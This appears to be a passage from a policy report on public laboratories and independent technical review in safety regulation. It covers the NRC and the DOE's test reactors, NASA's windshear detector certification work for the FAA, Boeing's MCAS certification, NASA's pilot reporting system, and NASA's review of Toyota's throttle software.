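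A second order that day, *Executive Order 14301*, put test reactors under the Department of Energy instead of the NRC. The goal was for three of them to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026, according to Nuclear News' *The deadline arrives* (2026). By 1 July, three companies had done so: Antares Nuclear and Deployable Energy at Idaho National Laboratory, and Valar Atomics in the Utah desert. Oklo's test reactor in Texas followed in August, less than a year after construction began. World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026) reports that the department cleared it for unrestricted operation in November.

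The department rewrote its own rules to speed up the programme. Michigan Public (2026) carried a report that the rewrite sharply cut security and environmental requirements. The department published the new rules only after the broadcaster NPR revealed their existence.

The NRC's October 2026 rule lets a company cite both test data and the department's authorisation of a reactor to help show that a commercial design is safe. A temperature measured with good instruments is useful whoever paid for the test. But an authorisation also includes a judgement about how much risk to accept, and the department making that judgement wants reactors built and has relaxed its own requirements.

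Newsroom America reports that the NRC has promised to evaluate commercial projects independently. How much NRC staff check independently will depend on how they reconcile that promise with the executive order's instruction not to revisit risks.

Section 170A probably does little here, because it covers work that the NRC arranges for itself. When a company cites the department's approval, the NRC has not hired anyone, so nobody has to disclose a conflict or request a waiver. The test programme could also make conflicts more common in the NRC's ordinary contracts. If a company has tested its reactor at Idaho, the NRC will find it harder to hire Idaho staff to check its application.

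### Speed and independence

The executive order blames the NRC for the small number of new American reactors. It notes that only two reactors authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation, and argues that the NRC's hourly charges reward slow reviews. It adds that other energy sources carry risks, such as pollution, so rejecting or delaying a reactor can do harm. On this view, the NRC wastes time and scarce expertise when it repeats another federal department's review.

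In an interview for *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026), Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists instead blamed cheap natural gas and a lack of finance. If he is right, faster reviews will produce fewer reactors than the administration hopes.

Three serving officials told Camacho anonymously that the NRC made major decisions only with the consent of the Department of Energy or the White House. A department lawyer, Seth Cohen, sits on a steering committee that recommends changes to the NRC. The White House now reviews the NRC's significant rules before publication, and the president settles any disagreement. The review can also delay rules. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion in May 2025, but it was still under White House review in February 2026.

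David Wright, then NRC chairman, told senators in September 2025 that Cohen had spoken of the NRC "rubber-stamping" the work of the Energy and Defense departments. Another person familiar with the meeting said Wright had misrepresented a proposal for simultaneous reviews. NRC guidance issued in January 2026 lets its staff observe the departments' reviews, ask questions and raise safety concerns. Steve Burns, a former NRC chairman, welcomed the guidance but said the real test would be what the NRC did with designs the departments had already approved.

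The agency's leadership has changed too. Trump fired Commissioner Chris Hanson, a Democrat, in June 2025. Commissioner Annie Caputo, a Republican, announced her resignation in July. She cited her family and praised the executive orders, according to Nuclear News' *The NRC's Annie Caputo resigns* (2025), but two of Camacho's sources said she was protesting or expected to be fired. The NRC's new general counsel came from the Department of Energy. In January 2026 Trump made Ho Nieh chairman. The commission again had five members, three of them Republicans.

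The NRC had 2,885 employees in January 2025, by its own count. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that it had lost 510 people in 16 months and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). The departures included many senior executives and specialists. With fewer specialists, the NRC will probably depend more on outside reviews and be less able to recognise bias in them.

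The White House says that experienced NRC staff are carrying out the reforms and that regulation had stifled nuclear power for decades. Camacho's report describes outside influence over the NRC's rules and management, but it does not describe any licence that the NRC granted against its staff's advice. Two department officials denied that the administration's representative at the NRC had told commissioners how to vote on specific matters.

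Some supporters of nuclear power are also worried. Greenwald (2026), who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, considers reform essential. But she argues that an NRC licence helps American companies sell reactors abroad because customers trust it, and that this trust depends on the agency's independence, openness and expertise.

### France's merger

France's regulator, ASN, instead took advice from a separate public body, IRSN, which had its own researchers and normally published its opinions. The National Assembly rejected a merger of the two in 2023, but parliament passed it the next year, and they became a single authority, ASNR, on 1 January 2025.

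The government wanted quicker decisions as France prepared to build new reactors and keep old ones running longer. Supporters also argued that one body would use scarce specialists better and respond faster in an emergency. Opponents, including many IRSN staff, feared that managers responsible for a decision would put pressure on the experts advising them. With two bodies, the public could compare IRSN's advice with ASN's decision and ask the regulator to explain any difference. To preserve some of this separation, the law requires the new authority to distinguish expert assessment from decision-making in its internal rules.

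The merger put France's experts under the regulator, whereas the American laboratories are under a department that promotes nuclear power. But the regulator may have its own reasons to want findings that suit it, as the Atomic Energy Commission did after the semiscale tests.

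## How NASA built the FAA's test for windshear detectors

The Department of Energy's laboratories mostly help check calculations that reactor companies have already made. NASA did more for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) when the two agencies addressed windshear, a change in the wind's speed or direction over a short distance. NASA engineers worked out how to measure the danger, flew rival detectors into storms to compare them, and supplied the simulated storms for the test that manufacturers' products then had to pass.

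### The crash and the rule

On 2 August 1985, Delta Air Lines Flight 191 was coming in to land at Dallas/Fort Worth when it flew into a microburst, a column of cold air that falls from a storm and spreads out when it hits the ground. A plane crossing a microburst meets a headwind, then a downdraft, then a tailwind. The headwind raised Flight 191's airspeed to 173 knots, so the crew cut the engines almost to idle to slow back to 150. Then the headwind faded and the plane lost 44 knots in ten seconds. The crew recovered briefly, but violent gusts and a growing tailwind brought the plane down about 6,000 feet short of the runway.

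The crash killed 134 of the 163 people aboard at the scene, as well as the driver of a car, according to the FAA's *Lockheed L-1011 Delta Flight 191, N726DA*. Two more passengers died over a month later. The wind speed along the plane's path differed by 73 knots across the microburst.

The airport's ground-based wind sensors raised no alert until several minutes after the crash. *Airborne Trailblazer*, a NASA history (Wallace, 1994), reports that a couple of weeks later George Brown, a senior member of the House science committee, visited NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia and asked what a solution would cost. Roland Bowles, a Langley engineer, had been planning a research programme with an FAA manager for six months, but the only work under way at Langley was computer modelling. With Congress and the public demanding action, the two agencies signed an agreement on 24 July 1986, in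 which they acknowledged that there was "no assurance" that anyone could build a practical device that could detect windshear ahead of a plane.

The FAA had considered making airlines carry windshear detectors since 1979. It did so in September 1988, with a deadline at the end of 1993. The rule, *Low-altitude windshear system equipment requirements*, let an airline choose a system that warned pilots and guided them out, a system that detected windshear so that they could avoid it, or a combination. A reactive system, which sounds an alarm only once the plane is in the windshear, therefore met the requirement. Northwest, American and Continental got two extra years to explore forward-looking systems. In October 1988, an FAA official told manufacturers that the rule was "only the beginning" and that pilots needed predictive warnings (Spady, Bowles and Schlickenmaier, *Airborne Wind Shear Detection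 and Warning Systems*, 1990).

When pilots in NASA's flight simulators tried three ways of escaping a microburst, the choice changed their average recovery altitude by only about 20 feet, while starting the escape five seconds earlier changed it by almost 300 feet. NASA had to work quickly, because airlines that had already fitted reactive systems to their whole fleets would have little reason to buy anything better.

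### Turning wind into a number

A pilot cannot tell from a wind measurement in knots whether the engines can overcome the wind. Bowles therefore devised the F-factor, which expresses windshear as a loss of climbing ability. *A Windshear Hazard Index* (Proctor, Hinton and Bowles, 2000) derives it from the plane's energy. A plane has energy from its height and speed, and a pilot can trade one for the other. To gain energy overall in still air, the plane needs more thrust than drag. Engineers express this spare thrust as a fraction of the plane's weight, and a jet with a fraction of 0.17 can climb about 17 metres for every 100 metres it flies.

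Windshear reduces that figure by F:

F = (rate of change of tailwind ÷ g) − (vertical wind ÷ airspeed)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A shrinking headwind counts as a growing tailwind. Upward wind is positive, so a downdraft increases F. If F is larger than the spare thrust, the plane must lose speed or height whatever the pilot does.

Suppose a jet flies at 75 metres per second, and over one kilometre a headwind of 6 metres per second turns into a tailwind of 6. The jet takes about 13.3 seconds to cover the distance, so the tailwind grows by 0.9 metres per second every second. The air is also sinking at 4 metres per second. Then:

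F = (0.9 ÷ 9.8) + (4 ÷ 75) = 0.092 + 0.053 = 0.145

Over that kilometre, the wind costs the jet as much energy as it would need to climb 145 metres.

Turbulence can produce a very high F for a moment and then reverse it, which shakes the plane but takes little energy from it overall. NASA therefore averaged F over one kilometre, or about 15 seconds of flight at landing speed. Its engineers calculated that an average of 0.12 over that distance could endanger a jet in the worst case at low altitude. The FAA treats anything above 0.1 as hazardous and requires a detector to give an alert at 0.13. The example exceeds both levels.

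Whether a plane could fly through the example without losing speed or height depends on its spare thrust. Lewis, Yenni and colleagues (1992), in *Design and Conduct of a Windshear Detection Flight Experiment*, put the maximum for a fully loaded jet at 0.17 or more with two engines, 0.13 with three and 0.11 with four. Twin-engine jets have the most because they must be able to climb on one engine. By these figures, only the twin-engine jet would have enough. Proctor and colleagues give higher values, including about 0.15 for four engines, which would just be enough.

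But a jet coming in to land cannot use this thrust immediately, because its engines are running at low power and the pilot may take 5 to 10 seconds to recognise the danger and reach full thrust. In the Delta crash, F rose above 0.25, more than any of these jets could overcome even at full power. By contrast, about half of a sample of 251 microbursts had an F below 0.1. A detector that warned of every microburst would often raise false alarms, and pilots might learn to ignore it.

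Because F describes windshear's effect on the plane, NASA could use it to compare a radar with a laser or a heat sensor. F also let the FAA set the same alert level for every manufacturer.

### Flying into the storms

NASA's test aircraft was the prototype Boeing 737, which Langley had owned since 1974. It had a second cockpit in the cabin, where researchers could watch experimental displays while safety pilots flew from the front. As it passed through a microburst, a computer calculated F from the plane's airspeed, acceleration and other readings. The researchers treated this figure as the true value and compared it with each forward-looking sensor's prediction. The comparison also tested whether microbursts change slowly enough for a reading taken 3 to 5 kilometres away to still be useful when the plane arrives.

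Pilots first practised on hundreds of simulated microbursts. In the stronger storms they flew no lower than 750 feet and no slower than 210 knots, much faster than a landing airliner. They stayed out of any storm that the ground radar rated above 0.15.

In the summers of 1991 and 1992, the 737 flew through more than 75 microbursts and strong gust fronts around Orlando and Denver. Orlando's microbursts usually came with heavy rain, while many of Denver's were nearly dry. The second summer's flights almost didn't happen because both engines developed faults and technicians found the fuselage skin separating at some joints. Missing the summer would have delayed the flights by a year, because microbursts occur mainly in summer, and would have left manufacturers little time before the FAA's deadline. The repair crew worked around the clock and left the research equipment in place to avoid weeks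 of rewiring.

Arbuckle, Lewis and Hinton (1996), in *Airborne Systems Technology Application to the Windshear Threat*, report how the three kinds of sensor performed.

Radar did best. It measures wind by how moving raindrops change the frequency of its signal, although engineers had to filter out echoes from the ground and traffic. It cannot directly measure a downdraft across its beam, so NASA estimated that part of F from how quickly the air was spreading out. In 47 events where the radar's F exceeded 0.06, its readings had a 92 per cent correlation with the aircraft's measurements. This means the two sets of readings rose and fell together, but a radar that always read 20 per cent low could have the same correlation. Some warnings came 60 seconds ahead, and the radar also detected dry microbursts with only faint echoes.

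Lidar, which uses laser light in place of radio waves, worked acceptably in Denver, with a correlation of 78 per cent over 13 events. In Orlando it gave no alerts, although the plane met many windshears above the hazard level. Humid air and rain absorbed the light, and a failed part had cut the laser's power by at least half. NASA knew a better type of laser was coming but had decided not to delay the programme for it, so the result is stronger evidence against that instrument than against lidar in general.

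The infrared sensor was meant to detect microbursts by their cold air. It detected several, but in a limited analysis NASA found no direct relationship between the temperature change and F. Some microbursts slightly warm the air at the height of a landing plane, and harmless weather can cool it.

A manufacturer that sold only one kind of sensor would have had little reason to run this comparison or publish an unfavourable result. NASA was not entirely neutral either, since it had designed the radar system and helped pay for the other two. But it had to judge all three against the same measurements from the aircraft, which left less room for favouritism.

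The flights did not cover the worst storms. The highest F that the 737 measured was 0.17, while microbursts that caused accidents had values from about 0.2 to 0.36. The FAA needed simulations to test detectors in conditions that strong.

### Seven storms on tape

The FAA worked out its requirements for forward-looking detectors in a group that included NASA, airlines, aircraft makers and the vendors that hoped to sell the detectors. The FAA also asked NASA for a set of storms on which to test them. *Windshear Database for Forward-Looking Systems Certification* (Switzer, Proctor and colleagues, 1993) describes the resulting set of seven storms from NASA's weather model, including two that were each captured at two different moments.

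| Simulated storm | Highest F, averaged over 1 km | Why it is useful as a test |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas/Fort Worth, 1985 | 0.20 | The Delta 191 storm, with hail and moderate rain |
| Orlando, 1991 | 0.19 | Rain lies between the plane and the windshear |
| Denver, 1988 | 0.08, then 0.20 | Several microbursts grow and interact |
| Denver, adapted from 1982 weather | 0.29 | The microburst is narrow and its air is warm |
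| Denver, 1989 | 0.18, then 0.16 | There is very little rain for a radar to detect |
| Florida, invented | 0.16 | The storm is lopsided and the dangerous area is small |
| Montana, adapted from 1981 weather | 0.14 | The windshear is behind a gust front |

For each storm, the database gives the wind, temperature, rain and other conditions at points 50 or 100 metres apart. NASA and the FAA also specified the paths a simulated plane had to fly, including take-offs, curved approaches and abandoned landings. Along each path, the vendor's software calculated what its radar would receive from the rain and added recorded echoes from the ground. It then processed the signal to determine whether the detector would give an alert.

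Some flight paths tested whether a detector would give false alarms. On one approach in the Orlando storm, F never rises above 0.06, but it reaches 0.17 about 2.5 kilometres to the right of where the plane would land. A good detector should distinguish that danger from one on the plane's path.

The test depended on NASA's weather model being realistic. NASA could check the simulated Orlando storm against measurements from its 737, which had flown through the real one, but it had no such check for the invented Florida storm. The simulated storms also did not change over time, so the test could not show how a detector would respond as a microburst grew.

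### What the FAA had to take on trust

NASA supplied the weather for the simulation, so a vendor could not choose an easy storm. The vendors were responsible for the rest, which included recording ground echoes and writing and validating the software that simulated their own radars. A vendor could therefore make its simulated radar more sensitive than the real one, by mistake or on purpose, and pass a test that the real radar would fail.

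NASA had also released the database of storms in advance to the companies seeking certification, according to *Windshear certification data base for forward-look detection systems* (Switzer, Hinton and Proctor, 1994). A company could therefore adjust its detector until it passed all seven storms, without making it work as well in others.

The FAA had some means of checking the vendors' results. NASA had built its own radar simulation and tried the certification method on its experimental radar before the vendors used it, and it passed on what it learned. That probably helped FAA staff recognise implausible results. There were also some real measurements to compare. Matthews (1994) thanks staff at two of the vendors, Westinghouse and Rockwell Collins, for helping to relate data from their aircraft to ground-radar data. Still, the arrangement fitted the FAA's wider habit of relying on manufacturers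 for much of its technical evidence.

By June 1996 Westinghouse, Rockwell Collins and Allied Signal Bendix were all producing certified windshear radars, and they had more than 2,000 orders. Continental had started flying with one in 1994.

That July, USAir Flight 1016 flew into a microburst while landing at Charlotte, North Carolina, and 37 of the 57 people aboard died. The plane's certified reactive system gave no warning. NASA later reconstructed the storm, in which F reached about 0.3, and ran its simulated radar through it. The radar gave a warning more than 30 seconds before the plane would have met the windshear. Nobody could have tuned the radar to this storm in advance, so the result is more persuasive than another pass on the original seven. But both the storm and the radar were NASA simulations, and the ground echoes came from Philadelphia because NASA had none from Charlotte.

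Windshear accidents have become much rarer since then. In Electronic Design's *Making The Skies Safer*, Bowles puts the rate at one every ten years, down from one a year. NASA's *Wind Shear Accident Was Catalyst for Technology* reports that such accidents have virtually disappeared among American airliners, and credits better ground radar and pilot training as well as the detectors. These improvements came at about the same time, so it is hard to say how many crashes the airborne radars prevented. The FAA still lists some dry microbursts among the hazards that commercial detectors cannot pick up, although Arbuckle and colleagues wrote in 1996 that the technology existed to eliminate the windshear hazard for commercial aviation.

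### Why the programme worked

Windshear is a physical hazard that NASA could measure, so engineers who disagreed about the best sensor could settle much of the argument by flying a plane through a microburst and recording what happened to it. The flights needed a public aircraft and crew because no single vendor was likely to pay for tests that would also help its rivals.

The FAA's rule then gave companies a reason to use the results. Wallace points out that safety is hard for a manufacturer to sell, and that the rule created a market for detectors almost automatically. The extra time for three airlines also kept some customers waiting for the better product.

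Throughout the research, engineers from the three vendors that later won certification visited Langley often and telephoned almost weekly. Less than a year after the research ended, all three had radars almost ready for certification. NASA also offered its models to any interested company, which limited the advantage of Rockwell Collins, the firm that had modified the radar for NASA's flights.

This closeness carried a risk, because companies were helping to write the requirements for their own products. The working group chose smaller warning zones than NASA had tried in its simulator, except during the take-off run. Smaller zones reduce unnecessary alarms but can also delay warnings. In a 2013 notice, *Airworthiness Approval for Aircraft Forward-Looking Windshear and Turbulence Radar Systems*, the FAA still proposed to draw on the group's requirements for new guidance.

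NASA also faced less commercial resistance than a safety laboratory often does. Part of its job was to help the American aircraft industry compete, which in this case fitted well with making flying safer. The vendors stood to gain from evidence that windshear was dangerous and that radar could detect it. The airlines had to pay for the equipment, but they were already required to buy some kind of it.

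## What the FAA delegates to manufacturers, and what NASA collects for it

NASA helped the FAA design a test for one instrument, but it does not certify aircraft. The FAA does that, and it leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. NASA's regular job in aviation safety is to collect confidential reports of mistakes and near-misses from pilots and others who might not want to send them to the FAA.

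### How delegation works

The FAA approves the design of an airliner by issuing a type certificate. Each plane built to that design also needs its own airworthiness certificate. For a new design, the FAA and the manufacturer agree which safety requirements apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets them. The manufacturer then carries out the tests and analyses. Under delegation, an authorised employee of the manufacturer, instead of an FAA engineer, decides whether the results satisfy each requirement.

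The FAA has delegated work this way for more than 50 years, and most other countries' aviation regulators do too. In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization, a programme under which it authorises a whole company, which then runs a unit of employees to do the work. The company was supposed to handle familiar, low-risk parts of a design while the FAA concentrated on new or critical ones.

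In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (about a third) for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the plane, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87 per cent. These figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The report also cites FAA data showing that in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

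The percentages count all tasks equally, so a regulator could delegate 94 per cent of them and still keep every dangerous one for itself. To do that, it needs enough staff to work out which tasks are dangerous. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA set up the review after two 737 MAX crashes, with members from NASA, the FAA and nine foreign regulators. The review found that the office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and that some of these staff were new to the work.

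### What the FAA knew about MCAS

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines to save fuel. The 737 dates from 1967 and sits low, so the engines had to go further forward and higher. This changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In a tight, fast turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots pulling back on the control column felt the resistance slacken when it should have changed smoothly. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

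MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, MCAS activated four times. The two crashes killed all 346 people aboard.

In June 2013 a group of Boeing employees worried in writing that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep using the name inside the company but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA approved the plan. Boeing told the House committee that its staff had repeatedly named MCAS to the FAA and described it as new, and the committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden the existence of MCAS.

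The FAA's problem was that the details of MCAS were scattered across many documents and went to groups that had little contact with each other. The FAA and Boeing wrote 88 issue papers on difficult points they had to settle, but none dealt specifically with MCAS. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that FAA engineers would probably have demanded one if they had understood MCAS, and that it would probably have revealed how the tail could overpower the pilot's controls.

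Boeing then made MCAS much stronger. Its test pilots had found that the plane handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, so in March 2016 managers agreed to let MCAS operate at those speeds too. They also raised the limit on how far it could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. About three hours after the decision, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot did.

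Boeing says it told the FAA several times that MCAS now operated at low speed, and that FAA staff saw this in flight tests. But Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment, where an FAA engineer would have looked for the change. The FAA had originally kept the authority to approve the two main safety analyses covering MCAS. It delegated approval of one to Boeing in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, and certified the plane in March 2017.

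### Assumptions that nobody outside Boeing tested

Boeing assumed that a pilot would need one second to recognise a false activation and three more to respond. MCAS moved the tail at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move:

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct a movement of this size. But after the redesign, MCAS could move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds and then activate again.

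The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the figure, but it found a NASA study by Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the problem. A public laboratory therefore had relevant evidence four years before the FAA certified the plane, but nobody used it to challenge the assumption, and nobody designed tests of how ordinary crews would cope with MCAS.

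In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in internal documents, alongside a typical reaction time of about four seconds, but did not tell the FAA because no rule required it to.

The safety analysis also relied on a questionable probability. A failure that Boeing classed as "hazardous" had to be rarer than one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by one in a thousand, its figure for how often the plane would be in the relevant flight conditions. The failure itself could then be as common as one in ten thousand:

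1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

The review's members objected that this was not standard practice and that the factor of a thousand came from guidance on choosing flight tests. The factor also seems unsuited to a faulty sensor, which can make the software behave as if the plane were in those conditions.

The FAA's rules for modified aircraft made the angle-of-attack sensors easy to overlook. The rules require a new review of whatever has changed and whatever the change affects. MCAS was new, but it relied on sensors that were unchanged from the previous 737 and that it did not affect, so the rules did not require a new review of them.

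After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff drafted a review that found gaps in what Boeing had told them but no breach of the regulations. The House committee took this as proof that the system was broken. Democratic staff wrote its report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The technical review is harder to dismiss as partisan and reached similar conclusions about MCAS, though its members thought extensive delegation could be safe if the FAA stayed closely involved.

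### The 2020 law and Boeing in 2026

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates findings on a new and critical feature, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA must also approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and the law forbids managers from interfering with that work.

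The FAA had meanwhile taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for individual planes, in 2019 for the 737 MAX and in 2022 for the 787, which had production faults. From September 2025 the FAA and Boeing issued the certificates in alternate weeks. In July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could again certify all new planes of both types, because FAA and Boeing inspectors had been reaching similar findings (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The FAA has also raised its cap on 737 MAX production from 38 jets a month to 47. It imposed the cap after a panel flew off one of the jets in midair in January 2024.

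The alternating weeks gave the FAA a useful comparison, although Boeing's inspectors knew they were being evaluated. But these inspectors check whether a plane is safe and matches its approved design. MCAS was part of the approved design, so they would have passed it.

Design approvals are a better test of the new law, and several are still difficult. In October 2026, Ostrower reported in *Boeing and FAA hold final meeting to clear 737 Max 10* that the model's long-delayed approval could come within days. Boeing has asked one of its executives, Doug Ackerman, to review how it handles certification, according to Airways' *Boeing Taps Ackerman to Review Aircraft Certification*.

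### Judging the people instead of the plane

In *Watching the Watchmaker*, the sociologist John Downer (2009) argues that regulators of complex technology cannot avoid relying on its makers, because much of what engineers know about a machine is tacit, meaning that they learned it by doing the work and cannot fully write it down. An outsider who reads the test reports lacks this knowledge, so the FAA has to leave technical questions to the manufacturer's engineers and decide whether those engineers deserve its trust.

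Downer's later paper, *The Aviation Paradox* (2016), offers a reason why this has usually worked. He argues that experts can know how reliable jetliners are, but not how reliable reactors are, because airlines fly many similar planes and manufacturers change the designs slowly. Experience exposes mistakes that the original assessment missed. The 737 had half a century of such experience, but that experience revealed little about software that did something no earlier 737 had done.

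The windshear programme suggests that Downer's barrier is lower than he claims, at least for some hazards. NASA's engineers gained practical knowledge of their own, which the FAA could draw on. The FAA still had to trust the vendors in part, but it shifted some of that trust to NASA, which had less to gain from a pass. The programme took years of work on a single hazard, and no public laboratory could do the same for all 91 certification tasks on an airliner.

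MCAS fits the argument less well than it first appears to, because the FAA mostly lacked facts that Boeing could have put on one page. An FAA engineer would not have needed years at Boeing to see the danger in a single sensor or a ten-second reaction time.

The FAA was not judging the people who acted for it very carefully either. The Transportation Department's inspector general had warned in a report for 2012 that the new delegation programme greatly reduced the agency's role in choosing them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of these employees said they had experienced "undue pressure". Boeing's procedures also told them to try to resolve problems within the company before raising them with the FAA. A regulator that has to trust a company's employees needs at least to know whether they can speak freely.

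### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

Pilots also have reason to keep quiet, since admitting a mistake to the FAA could cost them their licence. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington. Pilots at another airline had reported a similar near-miss to their company, but airlines had no system for sharing such warnings with each other. The FAA wanted to create one but recognised that people might not trust the agency that could punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It asked NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in 1976 and is funded by the FAA.

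Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can send NASA a report. NASA's analysts, many of them experienced pilots, read it and may contact the sender for more detail. They remove the names of people and companies, and anything else that could identify them, before adding a report to the public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA can alert whoever is able to fix it. Under FAA rules, the FAA may not ask NASA who was involved, and NASA may not tell it.

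People who report an incident to NASA also get some protection if the FAA learns of it in another way. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. The waiver covers only inadvertent violations and excludes crimes and accidents. NASA dates the part of the form that carries the pilot's name and returns it so that the pilot can prove the report was on time. NASA says it has never revealed the identity of anyone who filed a report.

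The system received about 7,900 reports a month in 2017. NASA expected more than 100,000 in 2023, 52 per cent more than in 2020, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*. The system may not have the staff to make full use of them. Its director, Linda Connell, said in an older InvestigateWest article that its funding had been flat since 1997. About ten part-time experts looked at every report within three days, but only a fifth of reports went through the full process of calling the reporter, writing a summary and adding it to the database.

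The 2023 increase in reports may have been a sign of a healthy safety culture, as NASA said, but it could also have come from the recovery in air travel after the pandemic or a rise in dangerous incidents. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, warns that people often mistake the reports for valid statistics. Nobody knows how many incidents go unreported, or whether the share changes from year to year. Pilots who fear a penalty have an extra reason to report, and several people may report the same event. A hundred reports of a confusing runway sign are a good reason to inspect the sign, but they cannot show how often pilots misread it.

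## NASA's inspection of Toyota's throttle software

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator, also collects reports from the public, and these have the same limits as the pilots' reports to NASA. By 2010 NHTSA had thousands of complaints about unintended acceleration in Toyotas. It could not convince Congress that the cars' electronics were not to blame, so it asked NASA to inspect the electronics.

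NHTSA sets standards for how cars must perform and leaves the design to the manufacturer. It does not approve car designs the way the FAA approves aircraft, but it can seek a recall if it later finds a safety defect. It therefore has little occasion to read a manufacturer's software.

### Why NHTSA needed help

The throttle is a valve that controls an engine's power by regulating how much air enters the engine. In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle with sensors, a computer and a motor. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) counts 9,698 complaints of unintended acceleration that NHTSA received between 2000 and 2010, 3,054 of them involving Toyotas.

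In August 2009 a Toyota-made Lexus crashed near San Diego, killing four people. Investigators found that a floor mat had trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles in 2009 and 2010 because of trapped or sticking pedals, but many people still suspected the electronics. NHTSA had done only limited tests of them, such as placing a strong magnet near the throttle. At hearings in February 2010, members of Congress questioned the agency's technical ability and asked for a proper study.

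NHTSA enlisted NASA in March. About 30 NASA engineers worked on the study over ten months, according to Tech Briefs' *CodeSonar, Coverity Prevent, and Uno software*. The team included specialists in software, electronics, electromagnetic interference and human error. NHTSA agreed to reimburse NASA in full for the first part of the work and partially for the rest.

### Reading the code in Toyota's offices

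The software team worked from mid-April to mid-August 2010. According to its appendix to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, the engineers read the code in a Toyota building in Torrance, California, and later also at a law firm's offices in San Jose. They agreed not to take the code or design documents away. Because they worked on Toyota's computers, which were set up to the team's specification, they encrypted their own analysis tools and intermediate results.

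Toyota's engineers met the team four times a day. At the last meeting each day, they passed NASA's new questions to colleagues in Japan, who worked on them overnight, U.S. time. Toyota also flew in specialists on the throttle, brakes, cruise control and transmission, usually for a week or two each. NASA submitted more than 100 formal requests.

NASA described its access to the design and code as "unrestricted". DSHR's Blog (2019), summarising a lecture by the software engineer Philip Koopman, calls it limited. Both descriptions are partly right, because NASA could read the code and question the people who knew it, but only on Toyota's premises and for four months. Toyota supplied several versions of the software, but the team had time to concentrate on only one, for the four-cylinder 2005 Camry.

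This arrangement protected Toyota's secrets without limiting NASA to Toyota's own test results, and AI developers might accept something similar for model weights. But NASA still depended on Toyota's engineers to explain much of what it was reading.

### Looking for a fault that leaves no trace

Complaints of unintended acceleration were so rare that NASA could not simply drive cars until one misbehaved. Drivers reported about one event for every 1.4 billion miles. At that rate, even the 35 million miles of testing that Toyota reported between 2005 and 2010 would have had only about a 1 in 40 chance of producing one:

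35 million ÷ 1.4 billion = 0.025

NASA's engineers instead drew fault trees, diagrams that trace a dangerous event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Here the event was a throttle opening of more than 25 degrees that the driver had not asked for and that left no fault code in the car's computer. They identified two possible causes.

One was a double fault in the pedal. The pedal has two position sensors, and the computer compares their readings. If one sensor fails, the computer normally limits the throttle to about 15 degrees above idle. But two faults with specific electrical resistances, occurring in a specific sequence, could look like a driver pressing the pedal.

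NASA found half of this double fault in a pedal from a car whose owner had complained. A tin whisker, a hair-like crystal that grows from tin plating, had connected the two sensor signals. When NASA reproduced this connection in a test car, the accelerator became jumpy, and in some conditions the limit on the throttle did not work. Releasing the pedal still closed the throttle.

NASA never found the second fault in a customer's car. Its engineers also reasoned that single faults, which usually leave a trouble code, should be much more common than a specific pair of faults. If such pairs were causing the reported accelerations, dealers should have repaired many pedals with single faults, but Toyota's warranty records showed no such pattern.

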